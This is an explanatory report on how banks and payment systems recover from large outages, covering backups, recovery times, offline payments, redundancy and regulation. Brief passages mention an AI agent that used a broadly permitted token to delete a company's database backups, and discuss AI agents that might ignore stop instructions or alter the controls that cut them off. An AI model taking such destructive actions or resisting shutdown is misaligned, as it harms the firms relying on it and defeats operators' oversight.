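In 2001 South Korea's Fair Trade Commission approved standard terms for electronic banking that make the bank responsible for incidents that are not the customer's fault. The bank must also notify the customer if a power cut, fire or communications failure outside its control stops or delays a transaction. In the United States, federal rules generally give a bank ten business days to investigate when a consumer reports an error in an electronic transfer. If the bank needs longer, it usually has to credit the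 disputed amount provisionally. Congress and regulators wrote those rules for individual errors, but a bank that lost a day of records could receive millions of reports at once.

A bank can limit the harm by releasing the part of a balance that nobody disputes. If its rebuilt ledger shows £2,160 and the customer claims £2,400, the customer could spend the £2,160 while staff look into the other £240. If the bank pays disputed claims without proof, its shareholders bear the cost of any mistakes, and overpaying by 1% on £20 billion of deposits would cost £200 million. If it insists on proof, the cost falls on customers who kept no records.

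Losing loan records is likely to cost a bank more than losing deposit records of the same value. Depositors have a strong reason to prove what the bank owes them, while borrowers have little reason to prove what they owe. The bank could therefore still owe nearly all of its old debts while struggling to collect some of its loans. If the resulting loss exceeded its capital, the bank would be insolvent. Deposit insurance would then protect most households up to a limit, but the insurer would still need to know how much each customer had in the bank.

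## What must a backup survive, and how long does recovery take?

A bank with a good backup can avoid most of the work of rebuilding its ledger from other people's records. Adrian and colleagues argue that AI makes this more important, because financial firms can no longer rely on preventing attacks and must be able to recover from them.

Two measures show how well a bank can recover. The *recovery point* is the latest moment to which it can restore its data. It loses anything recorded after that. The *recovery time* is how long a service is down.

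For example, a bank might copy its ledger at midnight and lose the ledger at 15:00. If the midnight copy is all it has left, the bank loses 15 hours of entries. If a log of later changes survives on another system, the bank can apply those changes to the copy and lose almost nothing. This takes time, so the bank may have to choose between reopening early with old balances and reopening later with correct ones.

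The Australian pension fund UniSuper lost its main systems on 2 May 2024 and had fully restored them by 15 May, according to TechSpot. Members could log in again from 9 May, before the restoration was complete, but at first they would see their balances as of 29 April, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024). The fund had kept investing during the outage and updated the balances afterwards. Most people can manage with a ten-day-old pension balance, but a bank could lose a lot of money if it approved payments using balances that old.

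### What each copy protects against

A common rule is to keep three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. The rule works well against accidents that affect one copy at a time. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three fail that year is one in a million.

But if one administrator's login can delete all three copies, the bank can lose them all at once. An intruder could steal the login, or a faulty AI agent with the same rights could delete the copies by mistake, as happened to the backups stored with PocketOS's database. A bank therefore needs some copies that even its own administrators cannot destroy.

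An *immutable backup* is a copy that nobody, including an administrator, can alter or delete for a set period. A disconnected copy sits on storage with no permanent network link. *A Sheltered Harbor in a Cyber Storm* (2021), a paper by Dell Technologies, which sells such storage, and the American banking scheme Sheltered Harbor, describes a vault that combines the two. The vault's connection is normally off, and only equipment on the vault's side can switch it on, so an intruder who controls the bank's main systems cannot open the connection.

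| Threat | What helps |
|---|---|
| A disk fails | A second copy |
| One storage product has a defect | A copy on another kind of storage |
| A fire or flood destroys the building | A copy at another site |
| Someone with administrator rights deletes data | An immutable copy |
| An intruder reaches every connected machine | A disconnected copy |
| A cloud provider deletes or blocks the account | A copy with another company |
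| A false entry goes unnoticed for weeks | A copy made before the false entry |

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces UniSuper's outage to a setting that Google staff mistakenly left blank when they set up a private cloud for the fund in early 2023. The system gave the private cloud a one-year term by default and deleted it when the year ended. UniSuper got no warning, because Google sent warnings only when a customer had requested the deletion. UniSuper (2024) said it had duplicated its systems in two locations, but the deletion removed both.

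Accounts differ on which backups survived. TechSpot reported that UniSuper had lost access to its backups at Google, while Google Cloud says those in a separate storage service were unharmed and helped with the recovery. UniSuper credited backups held by another provider. The case shows the value of keeping copies outside the system they protect, but it does not show that UniSuper would have lost everything without a second provider.

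A blocked account is a better reason to keep backups with a second company, because it can cut a customer off from every copy in that account even if the data is intact. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, the company that had hosted PocketOS's database, and took Railway's service offline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) mentions this in a later update.

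### False entries older than the backups

An immutable backup can't be changed, but it still contains any errors that were in the data when it was copied. If a bank keeps daily copies for 30 days and a faulty program has been changing balances for 45, every copy contains errors. Adding 12 monthly copies would let the bank go back about a year with 42 copies instead of 365 daily ones. However, the newest clean copy might be up to a month older than the first false entry, so staff would have more genuine payments to restore.

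Some vaults scan their contents for signs of corruption. A scan could probably detect that ransomware had scrambled a database, but a balance changed from £500 to £700 looks like any other. A bank would be more likely to find that error by comparing its records with another firm's.

Old backups can also contain an intruder's software. One solution is to store account data separately from the programs that use it, so that a bank can load the data into newly installed software.

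### How long copying takes

The time needed to move a backup is its size divided by the speed of the connection. The government drive destroyed in the Daejeon fire held 858 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so moving that much data at 10 gigabits a second would take (858 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^10 = 686,400 seconds, or about eight days, not counting any time spent checking the data.

| Amount of data | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
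|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 858 terabytes | 79 days | 7.9 days | 19 hours |

These are minimum times, since connections rarely run at full speed and the storage itself may be slower.

Suppose the bank whose ledger failed at 15:00 has 20 terabytes to restore over a 10-gigabit connection. Copying takes 4.4 hours. If its computers can repeat the day's 15 hours of entries at five times the normal speed, that takes another 3 hours. The ledger could be ready by about 22:30 if staff started at once.

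A bank can plan to recover almost immediately after a fire, but Sheltered Harbor and Dell Technologies point out that this is usually unrealistic after an attack, because the data centre may have to stay shut while investigators work out what happened. The bank can save time by restoring its systems on other computers while the investigation continues.

### Rebuilding on clean machines

If staff restore data to an infected computer, the malware can damage it again, so they need to reinstall the software from a trusted source or use different machines. They can also test the restored systems in a "clean room", a set of isolated computers, before reconnecting them.

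The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild on a very large scale after the NotPetya malware hit it on 27 June 2017. The malware crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. It also wiped almost every online copy of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can use which computers. One copy survived, on a server that a power cut had taken offline. Semperis' *U.S. Indictment of Sandworm Highlights the Importance of Protecting Active Directory* places this server in Accra, Ghana, but two former heads of security at Maersk, Adam Banks and Andy Powell, said it was in Lagos, Nigeria.

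Maersk's many online copies gave it little protection because the malware could reach them all. The Lagos copy survived only by luck, and Banks said it shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The malware had not infected Maersk's mainframes or main storage network, so staff could still use the data backups, but the index of those backups was on an infected server.

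Estimates of Maersk's recovery time vary because they measure different things. Restoring Active Directory took nine days, though Powell thought it should have taken one. SC Media reported Maersk's chairman as saying that the company reinstalled its whole infrastructure, including 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, in ten days. Banks said the business took three months to get fully back online. A bank that sets a recovery time target therefore has to specify which services will be working by that time.

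Deloitte and IBM also supplied Maersk with 10,000 people to support its technology team of 2,000, and companies that had escaped the malware lent it cloud engineers. In a common-mode failure, many banks would need the same specialists on the same day. Ten banks that each needed as much outside help as Maersk would require 100,000 people.

### What to restore first

A bank cannot restore everything at once, because some systems need others in order to work. A sensible order is:

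1. **Identity.** Staff and programs need to log in before they can repair anything else, and the bank has to be sure that an intruder cannot log in too.
2. **Network.** Computers need working connections and name servers to find each other.
3. **Ledgers.** Staff restore the accounts and check the balances.
4. **Payments.** The bank starts sending money again once it trusts the balances.

The first two steps overlap because engineers need at least a basic network to reach the login servers. Payments come last because a bank can correct a wrong balance but may be unable to recover money it has sent to the wrong person.

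Staff also need to be able to read the recovery plan during an outage. When Google Cloud failed, employees at the software company GitLab could not open the company's handbook and struggled to remember whom to contact, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. A printed copy does not depend on the systems being recovered. At Maersk, Banks's assistant wrote the phone numbers they needed on a sheet of paper.

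### Access to money before a full recovery

Bank customers cannot wait three months for their money, so Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit American scheme, aims to give them their balances and some cash while their bank is still rebuilding its systems. Financial firms set it up in 2015 after a government exercise simulated an attack like the one on Sony Pictures in 2014. That attack disabled all of Sony's critical systems, including the backups, and the company took 27 days to restore basic operations.

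The American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor* describes a scheme in which participating banks copy their customers' account data each night, in a standard format, to an encrypted vault whose contents can't be changed. The vault is separate from the bank's systems and its other backups. Each bank also chooses a restoration platform, a separate computer system that can read the standard format. If everything else fails, the platform gives customers basic access to their accounts until the bank recovers or the authorities close it. Veritas (2023), which sells backup software for the scheme, says customers should regain access within 24 hours.

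Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025) reports more than 150 participants, covering about 72% of US deposit accounts and 70% of retail brokerage assets. The US has several thousand banks and credit unions, so most of the smaller ones are probably not members. The 72% may overstate how many accounts have working protection, because it counts accounts at every firm that has joined, whether or not the firm has finished building and testing a vault.

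The scheme's narrow purpose makes a fast recovery more realistic, but a bank still has to recover its loan records and normal payment systems by other means. The copies are nightly, so up to a day of transactions may be missing. A vault can also share a supplier with the systems it protects. Amazon's *AWS and Sheltered Harbor partner to help financial firms protect against ransomware* (2024) describes how to build a vault in AWS, where many banks already run other software.

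A bank whose balances are out of date can limit its losses by capping what customers spend. In September 2026, a Wyoming bank was still offline a week after a cyber incident and had no date for restoring service (Pape, 2026, *Wyoming bank has been offline a week due to cyber incident*). Seven of its eight offices were open, and customers could spend up to $1,000 a day on their debit cards. A bank with 20,000 cards and the same limit could lose at most $20 million a day, and would probably lose far less, because most customers would be spending money they had.

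### Estonia's copy abroad

Governments also hold records that banks need, such as land registers. Many of Estonia's state databases have no paper version. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies in a government data centre there. The copies include the land, population and business registers, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Estonia controls the servers, which have the same legal immunity as an embassy, so the arrangement is known as a data embassy. The site can also run the most critical services, according to e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*.

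Keeping copies abroad protects Estonia if a war or disaster destroys its data centres at home, but people can use the copies only if they can reach them. The National Audit Office of Estonia's January 2026 report, *Functioning of critical services in the event of a data outage*, found that official crisis plans covered problems with international connections but did not explain how telecom companies would keep cable networks inside the country running. A bank in Tallinn could not use an intact land register in Luxembourg without a connection to it.

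### Backups that nobody has restored

Before the Luxembourg site opened, Estonia sent copies of five of its ten critical databases to its embassies every three months. ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care* reported that auditors found nobody had tested whether the systems could be restored from those copies. The databases' owners thought a quick recovery was probably impossible, because they would also need working software and technical support. The auditors did not try to restore the copies, so it is unclear how many would have worked.

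Good public figures on how often restorations fail are hard to find, but even a low failure rate matters when a bank has many systems. Suppose it has to restore 200 databases, and each backup independently has a 99% chance of working. The chance that all 200 work is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two will fail. A full test would probably find such failures before an emergency, whereas a message that the nightly backup has finished shows only that the computer wrote the data.

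A useful test starts with clean machines and no access to the bank's normal systems. Staff record how long each step takes and compare the restored balances with outside records. Sheltered Harbor offers separate certificates for protecting data and for being able to recover, so a bank can have a certified vault before it has practised restoring customers' access to their money.

Adrian and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate several institutions and a shared supplier failing together. A bank that practises alone may assume that its restoration platform and outside engineers will be available, even though other banks could need them at the same time.

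## How could people pay and communicate while the networks are down?

Banks can take days to restore their systems, and customers still need food and fuel in the meantime. Cash and offline card payments can cover some of these purchases, but only if shops and customers have prepared.

On 1 December 2026 the think tank OMFIF published a survey of 25 central banks with Giesecke+Devrient, which sells banknotes and digital currency technology. More than 70% thought that losing their country's largest payment provider for 24 hours would pose a critical or significant threat to financial stability, Tronco reports. Only 8% thought offline payments would be widely available (Jones, 2026, *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*). The other 92% were split evenly between expecting none and expecting only limited or proprietary ones. These percentages fit 24 answers (2,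 11 and 11), so the 8% is probably two central banks.

*Digitales Zentralbankgeld* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) reports that the three largest providers handle three quarters of transactions in 57% of the markets surveyed. The survey also found that 71% of the central banks wanted governments to step in on offline payments. Its report recommends central bank digital currencies as one remedy, which would benefit Giesecke+Devrient. The survey's threat ratings are opinions. The TARGET outage of 2025 caused no bank run, but people could still buy groceries by card that day. They might not be able to if a large card processor failed.

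### Card payments without a connection

*Offline Payments* (Aboulaiz, Akintade and colleagues, 2024), a note by Federal Reserve staff, distinguishes hybrid from fully offline payments. A hybrid payment needs no connection at the time of sale but needs one later to complete. A fully offline payment moves money from one device to another without either ever having to connect. The researchers found no fully offline system in commercial use, and most services sold as "offline" were hybrids.

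In a typical hybrid card payment, the shop's terminal checks that the card is genuine and stores the details of the sale, and the customer leaves with the goods. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the payment to the customer's bank for approval. If the bank refuses, the shop loses the money. Some terminals delete stored payments after a set time, commonly 24 to 72 hours, so a shop could lose the first day's card payments in a four-day outage.

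A shop can lose much of its profit even if banks later refuse only a few of its offline payments. Suppose a grocer takes 500 offline payments of £30 and would normally make a 3% profit on the £15,000, or £450. If banks refuse 2% of the payments, the grocer loses £300 of that profit. If they refuse 5%, the grocer loses £750 and would have done better to close. Shops can reduce the risk by limiting the size of each offline purchase or the total they accept.

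India's UPI Lite, another hybrid, handles the credit risk differently, by having users load money into a wallet on their phone while they are online. The app tracks the balance, and users can make small payments offline, which settle when the phone reconnects.

### Sweden's offline cards

Sweden has moved the risk from the shop to the bank that issued the card. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out an agreement between the central bank, commercial banks, Visa, Mastercard and retailers. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers food, medicine and fuel during disruptions of up to seven days. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains how a purchase works:

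1. The terminal tries to reach the customer's bank and fails.
2. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN.
3. The card's chip approves the purchase if it is within the limits.
4. The terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. The bank then takes the money from the customer's account and the shop gets paid.

The card networks agreed to aim for a limit of at least 2,000 kronor (about €200) per purchase. The chip also limits total offline spending to an amount meant to cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. The running total resets the next time the customer's bank approves a payment online.

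The card's chip cannot check the account balance offline, so a customer with 500 kronor in the bank could buy 1,200 kronor of groceries, and the bank would in effect be lending the other 700. Banks therefore issue offline cards only to customers they would allow to overdraw. Most of the customers excluded by this rule are under 18, but it may also exclude some adults with very little money, who are the least likely to have savings in cash.

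Contactless cards and phone wallets do not work offline, and the offline card scheme covers fuel only at staffed petrol stations, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). Some older cards have lower limits until the bank updates or replaces them. Shops have to wait for the money from offline sales, so a grocer might need to pay for a week's wages and deliveries before receiving any of it. The terminals also need electricity.

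The Riksbank is now studying an offline version of Swish, a mobile payment service that 91% of people in its latest survey had used in the previous month. It considers this a priority because more shoppers are paying by phone.

### Digital cash and double spending

A fully offline payment system has to prevent double spending, where someone uses the same money twice. Suppose Anna has €50 stored on her phone and copies the phone's data. She pays Ben €50, restores the copy and pays Carla the same €50. Both payments look genuine because Carla's phone can't check a central ledger to see whether Anna still has the money.

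Designers therefore store the money in a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip meant to stop Anna from copying or restoring the balance. The planned digital euro would work this way. *The offline digital euro* (Golemanov, 2026) describes the design that the European Central Bank presented in April 2026, in which the payer's chip would subtract the amount and the recipient's chip would add it. The payment would be final at once, and the recipient could then spend the money without going online.

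Golemanov worries most about someone breaking a chip's security, since a method that works on one phone may work on every phone of the same model. The counterfeit money would look exactly like real money, so the central bank could notice only that the totals did not add up. If it had issued €1 billion of offline money and people handed back €1.002 billion, at least €2 million would be counterfeit, but the bank could not tell who had created it or which devices to block.

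Golemanov suggests giving each unit of money a serial number and a signed record of every transfer. If someone copied a unit and spent it twice, its record would split into two conflicting versions, which the central bank would see once both came back online. This would not stop the fraud at the time of payment, and the record could make payments less private than cash.

People can also lose offline money if their phone breaks or is stolen. The bank usually cannot refund them because it does not know how much was on the device. The Payments Association's *Offline settlements with a digital pound* explains that in some designs, a transfer that fails halfway takes the money from the payer even if the recipient never gets it. Designs in which the two devices confirm the payment with each other can recover the money.

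Aboulaiz and colleagues also describe OPERA, a fully offline system that researchers had tested in a laboratory. It prevents copying with a special memory that lets a device read each token only once, but ordinary phones do not have this memory.

### Who can still pay in cash?

Cash avoids all of these problems, but in November 2026 the ECB reported that cards had overtaken it in euro area shops (Koroes, 2026, *Cards overtake cash at eurozone points of sale*). In Sweden, where the shift has gone further, 67% of the small businesses that the Riksbank surveyed in autumn 2025 accepted cash. The share was much higher among those selling food, medicine and fuel. In December 2025 the Swedish government proposed requiring grocers and pharmacies to take cash, with some exceptions.

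In the same survey, 86% of businesses said they could accept payments without their usual internet connection, most often in cash or through Swish. Swish still needs a mobile or internet connection, so the 86% figure is more relevant to a lost connection at one shop than to a failure of every network.

In February 2026, an attack on the payment processor BridgePay left some American merchants taking only cash. This was a fairly easy test of cash as a fallback, because the attack hit one processor and the power stayed on. Customers without cash could presumably still withdraw some from an ATM.

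Paying and communicating were much harder during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Power failed shortly after midday and did not return to some areas until the next morning. Card terminals and cash machines stopped working across both countries, so people could spend only the cash they already had, and only in shops that could open. Phone and internet services failed too, with effects as far away as Morocco and remote villages in Greenland, according to the ITU. Sweden's offline cards would have helped only in shops with backup power or charged terminals.

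A working cash machine can also run out of cash. Suppose one holds 500,000 kronor and customers normally withdraw 50,000 a day. The cash would last ten days, but only two if withdrawals rose fivefold. After that, customers would depend on the vans that refill the machine.

Sweden had trouble with those deliveries in 2025, when the cash machine company Bankomat started running its own vans. Between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were out of service at times, although no payment network had failed. Some supermarkets also give out cash, and one chain, ICA, accounted for about 41% of the withdrawal points that Swedish banks counted towards their legal obligations. But only customers of two banks can withdraw cash at ICA's tills, and only if the shop has enough.

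### What households can keep ready

The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026) advises households to keep 1,000 kronor (about €100) in cash per adult, in several denominations. The amount should cover about a week of essential purchases. The Riksbank also recommends having cards from two networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, and a mobile payment service. People who normally pay by phone should keep their physical cards and PINs to hand.

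A second card from another bank is safer, because two cards from the same bank would not help much if that bank's systems failed. Households also need to withdraw the cash before a crisis. If 500 people each took out 1,000 kronor on the first day of an outage, they would empty the machine in the example above.

Which methods work depends on what has failed:

| What has failed | Ordinary card payment | Swedish offline card | Cash machine | Cash at home |
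|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shop's internet line | Only if the terminal has another connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All data networks in the area | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The customer's bank | Usually not | Uncertain, because the scheme is for lost connections | Usually not | Yes |
| Electricity | Only with backup power in the shop and the network | Only if the terminal has power | Usually not | Yes, if the shop can open |

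### Could people pay with written promises?

Ireland managed without its main banks from 1 May to mid-November 1970, while an industrial dispute kept them closed. People still used notes and coins, and they kept writing cheques (written instructions to a bank to pay someone), although nobody could deposit them. A farmer who received a £50 cheque could sign the back and use it to pay a supplier, who could pass it on again.

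The cheques were a form of credit, because nobody could confirm that the person who wrote one had the money. Someone with £100 in the bank could write cheques totalling £1,000 to different people, spending the same money more than once. Shopkeepers and publicans helped limit this because they knew many of their customers and had a fair idea of who would pay. When the banks reopened, they had months of cheques to process.

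Paper credit on this scale would be harder to repeat. Many people no longer have a chequebook, and most British cheques are marked "account payee", so the recipient cannot pass them on to someone else. A supermarket cashier knows little about most customers' finances. The Irish also had some warning of the closure, and they could expect the banks to reopen with their records intact. If an AI-driven failure damaged bank records, a shopkeeper would have to judge whether the customer was honest and whether the bank could work out how much money the customer had.

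A village shop could still write down what its regular customers owe. That might work for a few weeks if its suppliers also let the shop pay later.

### Calls and messages without the usual networks

Cash works when two people meet, but engineers repairing a bank's systems may be in different cities. They need other ways to communicate, most of which have far less capacity than a mobile network:

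| Method | Capacity | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority calling | A small share of the network's calls | The network must still be working |
| Satellite phone | Some calls and short messages over a wide area | Few people have one, and it needs a clear view of the sky |
| Broadcast radio | Any number of listeners | Listeners cannot reply |
| Amateur radio | One conversation at a time on each frequency | It needs trained operators |
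| Courier | Very large files | Travel time |

Priority calling connects certain users' calls ahead of others. The United States offers it to officials and to staff in essential services, including banking, and the UK has a similar scheme for emergency responders. It helps when too many people are calling at once. It would not have helped on the Rogers network in 2022, because the core network itself had crashed.

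A satellite phone works without the local network, but the person at the other end also needs a working phone. Capacity is also limited. Each of the original satellites of Iridium, one of the main operators, could carry roughly 1,100 calls at once, over an area thousands of kilometres wide. Some ordinary phones can now send short texts by satellite, which use much less capacity than calls.

Broadcast radio is the best way to reach the public, since a transmitter needs no more capacity to reach a million listeners than to reach one. During the 2025 blackout, many people in Spain and Portugal followed the news on battery-powered and car radios. A bank or government could use radio to announce which shops and branches were open, but only if the station had backup power.

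Amateur radio operators can reach other continents without relying on a network. If a 50-word message takes three minutes to read out and confirm, one frequency can carry 20 messages an hour. Amateur radio is useful for asking for medical help or telling relatives that someone is safe, but it is unsuitable for payments because anyone can listen in, and the rules generally forbid amateurs to encrypt messages or handle business traffic.

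Couriers can carry far more data than any of these. Carrying a one-terabyte drive across a city in 30 minutes moves data at an average of about 4.4 gigabits a second (8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1,800 seconds). ICBC's New York brokerage reportedly used a courier this way after the 2023 ransomware attack.

All of this is easier if staff already have a paper list of whom to contact. It should include phone numbers on more than one network, home addresses, a time and place to meet if no phone works, and the names of people who can approve urgent decisions. AI can imitate voices, so staff need a way to check an unexpected instruction, such as a code word agreed in advance.

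### Can staff still work by hand?

Paper procedures are useful only if people know how to follow them. The ITU argues that in many sectors, manual skills and fallback equipment have disappeared or are no longer tested. Its scenarios include hospital staff who cannot find patient information without electronic records, and bank branches with no cash to hand out. The argument rests on expert judgement rather than a measurement of what staff can do. The ITU's best practical example is from aviation, where special training programmes now teach pilots to fly without satellite navigation.

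Backup plans for payment failures have had mixed results. They worked fairly well after the attack on the American banks' technology supplier, but only a few dozen hand-entered payments got through TARGET's emergency channel.

The low number at TARGET does not necessarily mean staff had lost their skills. If an experienced clerk needed two minutes per payment, 300,000 payments would take 1,250 clerks a full eight-hour shift. Training cannot solve a problem of that size, so banks have to decide in advance which payments to make by hand. Welfare payments and wages would be sensible priorities, because the recipients may have no savings. Where many recipients use the same bank, one bulk transfer could replace thousands of separate entries, provided staff had a recent copy of the payment list.

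## Do second providers, slower patching and regulation reduce the risk?

Banks would need manual payments less often if a second system could take over when the first failed. A second system helps less if many faults would stop both at once.

### The arithmetic of duplicates

Suppose two systems are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down together 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), which is less than an hour a year. But if a tenth of each system's downtime comes from faults that stop both, those faults alone take out both systems 0.1% of the time. The other 0.9% is independent and adds about 0.008% (0.9% × 0.9%), for a total of about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent systems.

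In general, if each system is down a share p of the time and a fraction β of that downtime is shared, both are down βp + ((1 − β)p)² of the time. With p = 1%, this gives:

| Share of downtime common to both systems | Both down together | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |
| 100% | 1% | 88 |

Even if 10% of the downtime is shared, a second system is well worth having because it cuts total downtime from 88 hours to 9.5. Adding a third system exposed to the same shared faults would only cut it to 8.8 hours, while keeping two systems and halving the shared part to 5% would cut it to 5.2. A bank with two providers may therefore gain more by removing dependencies they share than by hiring a third.

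Switching between the systems also has to work. If one switch in 20 fails, the bank is down for about 4 more hours a year (5% of 88).

### Why two clouds may not be independent

A bank that uses two cloud companies with separate data centres may still run much of the same software in both. If it installs one security program on all its computers, a faulty update can crash them in both clouds. If staff log in to both clouds through one identity system, they lose access to both when that system fails. Some developers offer the same AI model through several clouds, so a flaw in the model could affect the bank whichever cloud it used.

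The same problem exists between banks. They often use the same or very similar technology, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a report by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole.

To make its two systems different, a bank would need separate software and logins, and preferably separate teams. It would have to test every new feature twice, patch two sets of programs and keep two ledgers in agreement. If the link between the ledgers broke, the bank would have to stop using one or risk letting a customer spend the same £100 twice. A full copy of the data in a second cloud also gives thieves another place to steal it from. If each cloud has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is nearly 2%.

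If a bank cut the shared part of its downtime from 10% to 1%, it would avoid 7.7 hours of outages a year. If each hour costs the bank £200,000, that would save about £1.5 million a year, and a separate engineering team could easily cost more. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers and other banks.

A simple fallback is cheaper than a full duplicate. Shelby proposes that firms classify their AI systems by how critical and how replaceable they are, and decide in advance what to use if one fails. A bank could replace a failed fraud model with a few fixed rules, such as a low limit on payments to new recipients. The rules would catch less fraud, but they could run on the bank's own computers and share few dependencies with the model.

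### Limiting how far a fault can spread

Banks can also limit the damage after something goes wrong. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter to the heads of the euro area's largest banks, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board advises them to assume that intruders will get past their outer defences.

A bank can limit an intrusion by dividing its network. An intruder might reach all 10,000 computers on a single network, but only 500 if the bank splits it into 20 separate, equal parts. This works only if no single login opens every part, so the system that manages logins needs especially strong protection.

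Another way to reduce the risk is to give each person, program or AI agent only the access it needs for its task. For example, an agent that investigates failed payments could be allowed to read the ledger but not change it. PocketOS might have kept its database if the token its agent found had had narrower permissions.

Staged updates limit the damage from a bad change. If a bank updates 100 of its 10,000 computers and waits an hour before updating the rest, an update that immediately crashes computers will take down only 1% of them. A fault that appears only under heavy load could still pass the trial. The Windows defect behind November's Microsoft 365 outage, for instance, dated from July.

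Staff need a way to stop an automated process quickly. An AI agent that issues 100,000 commands a day would issue about 700 in the ten minutes it might take to find someone who could stop it. Cutting off the agent's access is safer than telling it to stop, because it works even if the agent ignores the instruction, but the agent must not be able to change the control that cuts it off. Staff then have to find any half-finished payments and take over the work. The bank should practise all of this so that staff know how to do the agent's job before an emergency.

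According to the ESRB, automatic stops give attackers less time inside a system but risk interrupting the service. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that such controls can be costly and difficult to introduce. Old bank systems are a particular problem because their designers often gave little thought to security.

### How quickly should banks patch?

Software makers have often had up to 90 days to repair a serious flaw before anyone published it. Attackers then needed more time to turn the published flaw into a working attack. The ESRB reports that AI can shorten the whole process to well under a day. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it repairs. If they build an attack before a bank has tested and installed the patch, the bank has no safe option.

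How long a bank should test a patch depends on the system. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and every two days of testing halve that chance. For an ordinary system, an outage costs £1 million and a successful attack £10 million. The chance of an attack is 0.02% a day if attackers are slow and 0.1% if they are fast.

For a central payment system, both an outage and an attack cost ten times as much. The system is not on the public internet, so the chance of an attack is only 0.01% a day even with fast attackers. The expected cost of each choice is:

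| Days of testing | Ordinary system, slow attackers | Ordinary system, fast attackers | Payment system, fast attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £200,000 |
| 2 | £14,000 | £30,000 | £120,000 |
| 4 | £13,000 | £45,000 | £90,000 |
| 6 | £14,500 | £62,500 | £85,000 |
| 8 | £17,250 | £81,250 | £92,500 |

With slow attackers, the cheapest choice in the table is to test for four days. With fast attackers, the bank should patch an ordinary system at once but still test for about six days before patching the payment system. These figures are invented, and a bank would struggle to estimate its own, but they show why a single deadline for every system would be a mistake. A bank can also make waiting safer by taking a system off the internet or restricting who can log in.

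Supervisors now recommend patching faster and in order of risk. Buch advises banks to start with the systems most exposed to the internet, then move on to cloud and internal systems. She wants banks to have emergency procedures for quick repairs that don't make systems unstable, enough staff to carry them out, and contracts that hold suppliers to the same pace. Her letter gave banks until 31 October 2026 to submit their plans but, unlike the NCSC's advice on urgent patches, set no deadline in hours for installing a patch. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities also want firms to consider how their systems depend on each other when deciding what to patch first, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

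AFME, a trade association for large banks and other financial firms, told the ECB in a letter, *Frontier AI* (2026), that its members might need to accept more downtime to install patches. It asked supervisors to allow this and to tell firms privately, because a public announcement could undermine confidence. But customers who don't know to expect more interruptions have no reason to keep cash or a second card ready.

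### Rules in the EU, the UK and the US

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. Supervisors used those registers to decide which suppliers were critical, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains.

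The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including cloud, data centre and network providers, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and the telecom operator Orange (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). Supervisors can inspect these companies and require reports from them. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* put the initial number of supervisors at about 30, fewer than two per company.

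UK rules require a bank to identify the important services its customers use and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption it could allow. For example, it might set a limit of 24 hours for a payments outage. It then has to show that it could stay within this limit in a severe but plausible failure. Shelby points out that a time limit misses an AI model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. A bank could add a limit on errors, such as treating its fraud model as failed once it blocks more than 1 in 200 legitimate payments.

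The UK also oversees critical third parties directly. The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no company until the Treasury named the first four in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). Tech Monitor says these companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. Lewis Silkin expects the Treasury to name more companies, according to its article *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

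The United States relies on general banking rules and guidance. When the ECB told banks to speed up their repairs in May 2026, US regulators had set no formal expectations about AI's effect on cyber risk, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). American banks still have duties that apply whatever the cause of a failure. For example, they generally have to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal regulators can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

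| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical suppliers first named | 19, in November 2025 | 4, in July 2026 | No comparable public list |
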